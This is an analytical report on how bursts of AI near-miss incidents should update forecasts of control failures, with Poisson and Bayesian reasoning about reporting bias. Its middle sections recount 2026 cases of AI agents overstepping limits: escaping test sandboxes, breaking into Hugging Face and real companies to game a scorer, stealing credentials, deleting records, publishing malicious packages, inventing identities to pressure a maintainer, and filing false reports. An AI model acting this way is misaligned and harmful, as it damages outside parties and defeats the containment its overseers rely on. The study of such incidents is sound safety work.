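# Using clusters of near-miss incidents to update forecasts of AI control failures

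## What a burst of near misses can and cannot show

Near-miss analysis means counting events that almost caused serious harm and using the count to judge how likely that harm is. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on it for decades, and hospitals adopted it later. Between July and October 2026, several AI developers disclosed within weeks of each other that their systems had acted outside their authorised limits. Forecasters and laboratories then had to decide how much such a burst should raise their estimates of the chance of something much worse.

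A burst of near-miss reports can have several causes. AI systems may have begun to overstep their limits more often. Developers may also have been running the systems more or searching their records more thoroughly, or one company's disclosure may have made others more willing to report their own near misses. Each cause calls for a different revision to the forecast, but the number of reports alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

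### Near misses, control failures and clusters

An AI near miss is an event in which a system acts outside its authorised limits and a much worse outcome is possible but does not follow. In a control failure, the system also acts outside its limits, but its operators cannot stop it in time and severe harm results. A cluster is a group of similar near misses that occur in a short time and in greater numbers than expected from the earlier rate.

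Other sources define near misses and incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts as a near miss any event that could have caused real-world harm but did not, and reports no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the public AI Incident Database accepts near-harm events, while a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act requires actual harm. California's SB 53 covers loss of control of a frontier model only where it causes death or bodily injury, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. Two registers covering the same months could therefore record very different numbers of events.

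A more familiar case is two aircraft passing too close to each other. *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*, from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, counts any encounter at less than 500 feet and any that a crew member reports as a collision hazard. The second criterion depends on the crew member's judgement. The encounters also differ in how close they came to a collision. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics separates those that would probably have ended in a collision if neither pilot had acted from those in which direction and altitude made a collision improbable anyway.

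### Why forecasters count near misses at all

Serious accidents in a well-run industry are too few to support a statistical estimate and too harmful to learn from by trial and error. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, gives this as the reason high-hazard industries began studying near accidents. Near accidents supply more cases, which helps because even a thorough investigation of one crash may leave it unclear whether an earlier condition helped cause it or was a coincidence.

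Near misses can far outnumber collisions, as they did around Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided there, killing all 67 people on board. KBIA (2025), a public radio station in Missouri, reported figures for October 2021 to December 2024 from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US air accident investigator. In that time the airport handled 944,179 commercial operations, and there were 15,214 close-proximity events between airliners and helicopters, or about 16 for every thousand operations. In 85 of these events, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. A forecaster who counted only collisions would have recorded none in that period.

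The organisations that held the data made little use of them, so the data did not prevent the accident. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data as part of the probable cause.

Forecasting accidents from a count of near misses requires an estimate of the conditional failure probability, q, which is the fraction of near misses that become accidents. Tamuz notes that engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries have long assumed that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. If so, q should be fairly stable. It corresponds to the step from failure to harm, which *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) separates from the chance of the failure itself.

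### How near misses become reports

The usual starting point for counting rare events is the Poisson process, in which events arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and no event makes another more or less likely. If the average is four events a month, one month may have two and the next seven. Monthly counts typically differ from the average by about its square root, which here is two.

Exposure, written N, is the amount of activity in which a near miss could occur, such as the number of evaluation runs (sessions in which a developer tests a model's behaviour) or the hours that AI agents spend working. The near-miss rate, λ, is the expected number of near misses per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone finds them. The expected number of near misses is therefore λN.

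The public sees only some of these. The detection probability, d, is the chance that anyone notices a near miss that occurred. The reporting probability, r, is the chance that a noticed near miss becomes public. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, set out the standard model for such records. Events follow a Poisson distribution with some mean, each event has a fixed probability of entering the record, and the reports then follow a Poisson distribution whose mean is the product of the two. Splitting that single probability into noticing and disclosing, and writing exposure separately, gives:

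expected reports = N × λ × d × r

Suppose developers carry out 10,000 evaluation runs a month, with an average of two near misses per thousand runs. We would then expect 20 near misses a month. If staff notice half of them and companies disclose 40% of those, we would expect four reports. The table doubles one factor at a time.

| Change | Near misses that happen | Noticed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
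| None | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Twice as many runs (N = 20,000) | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Twice the near-miss rate (λ = 4 per 1,000) | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Twice the detection probability (d = 1) | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Twice the reporting probability (r = 0.8) | 20 | 10 | 8 |

An outsider sees only the last column, which shows eight whichever factor has doubled. Modest changes also compound. If all four factors rise by half, the expected number of reports goes from four to about twenty.

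Better detection and fuller disclosure can increase the number of reports only until every near miss is public. In the example, one near miss in five becomes public, so these two factors together could raise the count fivefold at most. A lasting tenfold rise would also require more activity or a higher rate of near misses. Applying this limit requires some idea of what share of near misses went unreported before the burst, which is often unknown.

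### The rival explanations

Growth in activity is easy to overlook when a technology is spreading quickly. If agents work twice as many hours and each hour is as safe as before, near misses double. This is still a concern, because the chance of a control failure during the year also grows with the hours worked, but it calls for a different remedy than a fault in the newest models would.

Most readers who see a run of bad headlines will assume that the near-miss rate has risen, meaning that an hour of AI work or an evaluation run has become more likely to produce an incident. More capable models, wider permissions, or weaker barriers around test environments could each cause such a rise.

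Searching harder raises d, possibly by a lot. Hospitals usually measure harm to patients through incident forms that staff fill in. Macquarie University's *Incident rates may be severely under reported* describes a review, covering 22,589 medical records from studies in six countries, in which examining the records themselves revealed ten times as many harmful incidents. A hospital that switched from forms to record review could thus see its count rise tenfold while its patients were no less safe. Detection in AI could also improve. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

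Noticing near misses also takes judgement, as the Washington case shows. Homendy told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that an automated FAA system had flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classed none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period.

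Greater willingness to disclose raises r. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System gives pilots limited immunity from penalties if they report their own possible infractions, which Tamuz says encourages reports they might otherwise withhold. The number of reports changes with the incentives, and Tamuz concludes that swings in the total are not reliable signs of changing safety. By contrast, the safety manager of the Army brigade whose helicopter collided with the jet knew of no near-miss report about a near midair collision, according to Homendy, although radar data showed helicopters on two routes in that airspace coming within 500 feet of airliners 5.6 times a month. Willingness can also spread through reporting contagion, in which one disclosure makes others more likely, whether or not more incidents are happening.

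The Washington figures give a rough sense of how small d × r can be. Airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters near the airport through one voluntary programme. That is about one report for every four encounters within 500 feet, which averaged 5.6 a month, but one for every 260 encounters within one nautical mile and 400 feet of altitude, which averaged 390 a month. The comparison is loose, because the datasets cover different periods and pilots also filed reports elsewhere. Even so, it shows that we have to define a near miss before we can state a reporting rate.

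Two more explanations for a burst don't require a change in any of the four factors. One is chance. If reports follow a Poisson process with an average of four a month, about 5% of months will have eight or more.

A burst can also come from a common cause, a single fault that produces several incidents. This breaks the assumption that near misses are independent and makes bursts much more likely. Suppose the average is still four reports a month, but they come in batches of four, each from one faulty configuration that several teams share. Eight or more reports will then appear in 26% of months instead of 5%. Eight incidents from two faults are also closer to two pieces of evidence than to eight. AI registers have no settled way to handle this, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

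An incomplete record can make linked incidents harder to recognise. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) simulated counts in which each period's total depended strongly on the one before, removed some of the events, and fitted a model that did not account for the missing events. As under-reporting worsened, the estimated link between periods weakened.

### Weighing the explanations with Bayes' rule

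Bayes' rule specifies how far evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in odds, where a 20% chance is 1 to 4. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival is true.

Suppose a forecaster considers only two possibilities, that the near-miss rate has doubled or that it hasn't changed, and gives doubling a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Eight reports then arrive in a month when four would be expected at the old rate. A Poisson process produces exactly eight events about 14% of the time when the average is eight, and about 3% of the time when it is four. The likelihood ratio is about 4.7, which raises the odds of doubling to roughly 1.2 to 1, or a probability of 54%.

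That is a large revision, but nearly half of it disappears if the forecaster also allows for better detection. Suppose the forecaster instead starts with a 20% chance that the rate has doubled, a 20% chance that detection has doubled and a 60% chance that nothing has changed. The expected number of reports is eight whether the rate or detection has doubled, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1 and seeing eight reports leaves them equally likely. Each rises to 38%, and the chance of no change falls to 24%. Another year of eight reports a month would nearly rule out no change, but it still would not show which of the other two had happened.

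### Why the count alone cannot settle it

Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Different combinations of causes predict the same data, so collecting more of that data cannot distinguish between them. Brennan and colleagues point out that one solution always fits, in which every event was reported and the true rate equals the reported rate. Anyone who treats a rise in reports as an equal rise in danger is making a version of that assumption, in which d and r are constant even if they are not equal to 1.

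Extra variables do not necessarily help. The same paper simulated 5,000 small datasets of 50 observations each, in which the analyst knew which variable influenced reporting and which influenced the true rate. The estimates were so unstable that the analyst could not tell whether the reporting variable made reporting more or less likely, however strong its real effect.

Information from outside the count does help. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) name two sources in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*: a subset of records known to be complete, or an independent estimate of the reporting rate. They had the second for tuberculosis in Brazil, where separate inventory studies had estimated that the health system detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014. Nothing as good exists for AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system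 for near-miss surveillance, so forecasters have to assemble the missing information from several places.

Usage records can show how far N has grown. A comparison series is a second count that depends on the same attention or search effort as the incident count, so it can show how much of a rise in incidents those factors explain. In a look-back search, a developer reviews stored records for incidents that its staff missed when they happened. Suppose a developer applies its new search method to last year's logs and finds as many near misses per run as in this year's. After eight reports, the odds between better detection alone and a doubled rate were even. If the look-back result is ten times as probable when only detection has improved as when the rate has doubled, the odds become ten to one in favour of better detection.

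## The incidents disclosed between July and October 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. By mid-October, incidents involving models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also become public. Several of these near misses caused harm, although much worse outcomes were possible.

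Many of these incidents happened weeks or months before anyone disclosed them. A forecaster therefore needs each incident's event date, when it happened, and its report date, when it became public.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. OpenAI ran both as agents, which work through long tasks on their own, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended the test environments to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

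According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got around the network controls on July 8 through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They then found login credentials of Hugging Face users exposed on the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they used these credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to break into parts of the production systems that serve its users.

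*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents joined an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and some private data. They also modified a private code repository, but the change never reached production. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

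Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents in its research systems, and the next day its investigators found credentials that linked those agents to the break-in. Hugging Face's announcement came four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

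Descriptions of the attack also changed. OpenAI (2026) first described the agents as going after test solutions in Hugging Face's database. A week later, it added that they had also used four accounts on four other services. A month after the first announcement, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible.

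### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search the records of its cybersecurity tests. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents that the search had uncovered six days earlier. Each began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden data. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

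In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In four runs, the model obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, whose automated security systems removed it after about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed the package, including one that belonged to a security company. The model took that company's credentials and used them to enter one of its databases.

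In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. The model stopped after identifying the target as real.

The earliest of these three incidents dates from April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on July 27, and neither of the two it managed to reach had detected the activity.

The fourth incident happened even earlier, in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic discovered this in August, in a set of records that its first search had missed, and disclosed it on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic did not consider this incident more severe than the other three, though it had studied this one less closely.

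By then Anthropic had also revised its judgement of the first three incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the models' behaviour. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the original record. A forecaster who had classified the incidents as configuration errors at the end of July would have needed to reconsider about six weeks later.

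### Google, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

The Google and Meta cases both came from evaluations by Irregular, which had also supplied the tests in Anthropic's incidents. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) dates the Google case to May, when Gemini made three intrusions and stopped each time once it identified the target as real. In July, Meta's Muse Spark reached a real system that was confused with the intended target in the test. Bouke places both disclosures in August, and IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* reports that Meta's followed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

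Bouke classifies both cases as having effects outside the authorised limits but does not measure the damage. It is also unclear who first noticed the cases. Bouke found that most reports of incidents during evaluations omit the date of detection.

The UK case is better documented. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off some of their developers' safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all between July 25 and July 28. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

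In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. On July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI published its findings on August 4.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases it thought the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) described the actions as having affected real people and organisations, and found that Mythos 5's share came from 9 of its 43 runs. The two descriptions are compatible, because AISI also acknowledged limited effects in some cases. AISI did not treat the 19 actions as separate incidents,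 since most came from one agent's sustained effort. The episode could therefore count as one, ten or nineteen events.

### The Australian statistics portal

On June 18, an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs in Australia entered a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Much of the portal is open to anyone, but the government said the model had reached non-public areas.

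Bouke dates OpenAI's discovery of the event to August 11, when the company was reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity because of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that 84 days passed between the event and that email, and that four government systems were involved. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public on September 24.

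The extent of the harm was still in dispute that day. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged its model had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server, which forensic investigators were still examining. Neither side had found evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

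### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents on October 9. In one, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August.

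Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department on October 8. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, cite a department official who said that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic also found that a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July, and notified the police in early October.

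Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates these cases as much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal real-world impact. The White House nevertheless responded by telling all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models. It specified no penalties, but reports after October 9 may be more frequent partly because of this demand.

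### How long disclosure took

The delay between event and disclosure varied widely. The table compares incidents whose discovery date is at least roughly known. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Delay from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 8–13 | By July 16, by Hugging Face | July 16 | 8 days |
| UK AISI tests | July 25–28 | July 28, by AISI | August 4 | 10 days |
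| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | July 24, by Anthropic | July 30 | 3–4 months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August, by Anthropic | September 9 | 7–8 months |
| Australian portal | June 18 | August 11, by OpenAI | September 24 | 14 weeks |
| False police tip | July | Late September, by Anthropic | October 9 | 10–14 weeks |
| August visa applications | August | Late September, by Anthropic | October 9 | 6–10 weeks |

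The two incidents that security staff caught at the time or soon afterwards became public within ten days. Developers discovered the others only later, and those became public between six weeks and eight months after they happened. OpenAI discovered the Australian portal incident 54 days after it happened, and the disclosure came 44 days after that, for a total of 98 days. Better detection would shorten the first period, while the second depends on how quickly a company decides to report.

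### The same record by event date and report date

Bouke's audit provides a larger set of incidents for comparing the two kinds of date. It includes only cases made public between January 2025 and September 26, 2026 that have a primary source, such as a report from a developer, an evaluator or a government. Of the 22 cases that qualified, all but one occurred in testing or training. In the exception, an agent deleted a production database in July 2025.

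Most of Bouke's dates match the primary reports, but Bouke dates the Hugging Face intrusion to May, while OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues both date it to July. Agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving each other messages in May, which may explain the earlier date. Some agents also used exposed credentials on Hugging Face that month, but OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion. Bouke's table already lists the May messages separately, so dating the intrusion to May risks counting the same activity twice.

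The next table counts Bouke's entries by month, with the Hugging Face intrusion moved to July. It leaves out months in 2025 with no events or disclosures.

| Month | Events, Bouke's dates | Events, corrected | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| July 2025 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| October 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| February 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
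| April 2026 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| May 2026 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| June 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| July 2026 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| August 2026 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| September 2026 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2026, month unknown | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 22 | 22 |

There were two disclosures in the first half of 2026 and 17 in the next three months. The eight incidents disclosed in September all happened between October 2025 and July 2026, although to someone following the news, AI systems would have seemed to get worse throughout the summer, with September the worst month. Monthly disclosure counts show when organisations published, which can be months after their systems misbehaved.

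Sorting by event date moves the peak to May, two months before the Hugging Face disclosure. Thirteen of the 22 events fall between April and July. Two of the three events with no month probably do too, because they are among the Anthropic incidents disclosed on July 30, the earliest of which dates from April. Several companies publishing at once therefore does not fully explain the cluster. The cluster is some evidence that near misses became more frequent in the spring, but developers may also have run more tests then or searched their recent records more thoroughly than their older ones.

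The zeros for August and September are less informative because Bouke's search ended on September 26, two weeks before Anthropic disclosed the 19 visa applications from August. Since many incidents take months to surface, counts by event date will nearly always seem to fall in the most recent months. A forecaster who relied on those zeros might wrongly conclude that the problem had ended.

The counts are also too small and uneven to support close comparisons between months. Gemini's three intrusions share one entry, while Anthropic's July report accounts for three entries. Two of the 2025 entries are designed experiments whose effects never left the test environment. A second reader independently checked several of Bouke's judgements about each incident, but not the dates. The month of Gemini's disclosure is uncertain because Irregular's page gives dates in both August and September. Moving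 that disclosure to September would make the late rise slightly steeper but wouldn't change the overall pattern.

### The report of "tens of thousands" of incidents

On September 26, Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in the Axios article "Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents". According to unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The sources said the total could grow well beyond that.

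This figure combines successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards, in both internal testing and real use. Some of the tests were stress tests, in which developers try to make a model misbehave so they can fix the problem before release. Most of the cases had caused no known harm in the real world. An agent that tries and fails to leave a test environment designed to elicit such attempts could therefore count the same as one that enters a stranger's database.

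The number of incidents also depends on how many test runs companies conduct. Mills reports hundreds of thousands or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce a large total. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 attempts. But Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model could complete its task only by escaping, and the rate in ordinary work could be far lower.

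The count depends even more on how serious an event must be to qualify. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, it found the same four break-ins and no others of similar or greater severity. That result is consistent with thousands of lesser cases at the company, but it means that the larger figure cannot be used as the number of incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

The figure also doesn't show whether misbehaviour has become more common. Mills's sources placed the incidents in "recent months" but gave no starting date, number of runs or comparable total for an earlier period, so a forecaster cannot calculate a rate or compare it with an earlier one.

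## Deciding what to forecast, what to count and whether chance explains it

To avoid the problems with the Axios figure, a forecaster should decide what to count, over what period and out of how many runs before looking at the numbers. Anyone who has already seen a burst can find a definition that makes it look larger or smaller. The next step is to check whether the burst is bigger than chance would produce.

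### Forecasting reports and forecasting events

Every forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. Some questions resolve on what is publicly reported by a deadline, and others on what happened during a period, even if the news comes later. The same cluster of near misses can change these two kinds of forecast by very different amounts.

Suppose AI systems break into outside computers four times a quarter on average, and companies disclose half of these break-ins. The table shows the chances of five or more disclosures and of five or more break-ins next quarter, assuming both follow a Poisson process.

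| What has changed | Expected disclosures | Chance of five or more disclosures | Expected break-ins | Chance of five or more break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5% | 4 | 37% |
| Companies search old records and disclose what they find | 8 | 90% | 4 | 37% |
| Break-ins double, and companies still disclose half | 4 | 37% | 8 | 90% |

A surge in look-back searches would raise the forecast of reports from 5% to 90% without changing the forecast of events. A regulator planning how many staff it needs to read incident reports should use the forecast of reports, while a laboratory deciding whether to keep its agents running needs the forecast of events.

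One practical drawback of event questions is having to wait for the evidence. Bouke's list puts at least 11 incidents in the first half of 2026, and anyone who settled an event question on June 30 would have missed at least nine of them. The longest delay among the summer's incidents was about eight months, so a question about events in 2026 should stay open until at least the autumn of 2027.

Even a long wait does not help if a company decides an incident isn't worth mentioning. According to a post on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Google knew in July about Gemini's three intrusions in May. It disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it, because it did not think it needed to.

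### Live questions about AI incidents

Forecasting sites had questions open on AI incidents well before July 2026. On Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, the price of a question implies a probability. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* covers reports before 2033 and was priced at 88% in April 2025. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), a version with a deadline at the end of 2024, stood at 5% and resolved as No. The Hugging Face disclosures appear to meet the wording of the Manifold question. If so, they settle it, and its price can't show whether the next break-in has become more likely.

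Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is closer to a forecast of control failure. To resolve Yes, an AI system acting outside human control must cause over $100 million in damage, and traders gave this a 25% chance before the burst. The incident must happen in 2026 and be publicly documented by December 31. An attack in November that came to light the following March would count as a No, so the market's probability should fall towards the end of the year even if the danger does not fall.

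The definitions in other questions exclude most of the summer's incidents. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* stood at 21% in April. It covers companies worth over $10 billion that are harmed by agents their own staff started, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents mostly harmed outsiders. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* requires a deployed system, "not just a lab demo". All but one of Bouke's 22 cases occurred in testing or training, so a trader could reasonably argue that most of them don't count, even some that reached real companies.

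Questions can also require both an event and a report of it. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* requires both a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) after the market opened and an announcement by the laboratory. The price was around 41% in May 2026, while one automated trader that checked the criteria line by line put the chance at 18%. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* concerns whether the agents in the Hugging Face incident copied any OpenAI weights. In September, 14 forecasters gave it 7%. That could mean a 7% chance of a theft that is certain to be confirmed, or a 14% chance of a theft that has a 50% chance of being confirmed before the deadline.

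These prices do not show how the burst changed forecasters' minds, because the Manifold prices all date from before July and the Metaculus question about OpenAI's weights opened afterwards. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and complains that people game the resolution criteria of prediction markets. More accurate forecasters won't fix the second problem, because they will only predict the wrong quantity more precisely.

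### Forecasting the number of database entries

A forecasting question can be worded as if it were about incidents when it resolves on reports of them. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) concerns how many healthcare incidents "will occur" between February and May 2026, but it resolves on the number that the OECD collects from news stories. The OECD counted 59 for the same months of 2024 and 103 for 2025. Forecasters could do well by predicting news coverage, without any view on whether AI in hospitals was becoming more dangerous.

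A project that began at an AI forecasting hackathon makes the same kind of forecast for the AI Incident Database. It fits a Poisson model to the database's yearly totals and checks it against a negative binomial model, which allows the totals to vary more. For an unfinished year, the project divides the number of entries so far by the share of a year's entries that had usually arrived by the same month. It then simulates a range that should contain the true total 90% of the time.

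The project tested the model on past years, using only data from before each one. It forecast 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024, and the database recorded 98, 149 and 215. The average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple method that extended recent growth. But the simple method was closer in 2022 and 2023, and had the larger average error only because it predicted 160 for 2024. All three totals fell within the 90% ranges, but the project had adjusted the width of the ranges until they did. Three years are also too few to test the ranges, since ranges that were right only 70% of the time would still contain all three totals about a third of the time.

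The project's median forecast for 2025 was 302. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts the recorded total at 362, about 20% higher. It also gives 233 for 2024, compared with the project's 215, and notes that incidents from past years are still being added to the database. A forecaster therefore has to specify both the year being forecast and the date on which to read its total.

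The tests also left out the adjustment for unfinished years, which is the part a burst would distort most. Suppose 70% of a year's entries usually arrive by the end of September, and this year 300 have. The adjustment gives about 430 for the full year. If 60 of the 300 came from a one-off search of old records, only the other 240 should be scaled up, and the full-year estimate should be closer to 400. The number of entries also depends on who compiles them. According to the project, one person compiled half of the database's reports.

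Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare the database with a fuller record, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised it to 0.20 at most. The database had no entries about self-driving cars for more than half of the months. Break-ins by AI agents probably attract more coverage than minor collisions, so the database may track them better, but nobody has a mandatory record to check this against.

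### Fixing the definition, the unit and the severity

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing down four things before counting: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. For the summer's break-ins, the question might be: "Of the evaluation runs each quarter in which a model could reach the internet, in how many did the model enter an outside system without permission?" After eight years of running the AI Incident Database, McGregor also calls for specific incident types in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026).

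The choice of unit can affect a measured trend more than real events do. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. The two entries for 2024 described one case each, but some of those for 2025 described large groups of users, so the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The number of cases therefore rose at least 5,000-fold. Three of the 12 entries were about safety tests, not conversations with people at risk.

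Duplicates push the count in the same direction. The OECD's automated monitor has at least five entries that cover the Hugging Face intrusion. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated July 21, and two more entries followed within five days. One of these, OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dates the attack to July 22, more than a week too late. In August, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combined the intrusion with the Meta and Anthropic cases. In September, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combined it with the agents' use of a German programming site. Counting entries would therefore count one break-in several times and miss that the August entry covers three companies.

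A severity grade keeps failed attempts from swamping the serious cases. Four grades would be enough for the incidents of 2026:

| Grade | What the system does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tries to overstep its limits, but a barrier stops it | Failed attempts to leave a test environment |
| 2 | Acts outside its limits without entering a protected system | Visa applications, false police tip |
| 3 | Enters a protected outside system, with no known loss or damage | Gemini's three intrusions |
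| 4 | Takes or alters data or credentials | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, Claude Opus 4.7 |

Most of the Axios total would probably fall into grade 1, and a forecaster can track it separately. Two people should grade each incident without seeing each other's grades or the monthly totals. Grades will change as investigations continue, so the forecaster should keep the original grade alongside the new one. For example, Anthropic disclosed only later that Opus 4.7 had deleted records.

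### The rate behind Anthropic's 141,006 runs

Of the disclosures about the summer's break-ins at the big developers, only Anthropic's July report has a usable denominator. The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents. These involved six runs, because Claude attacked the same organisation in four of them.

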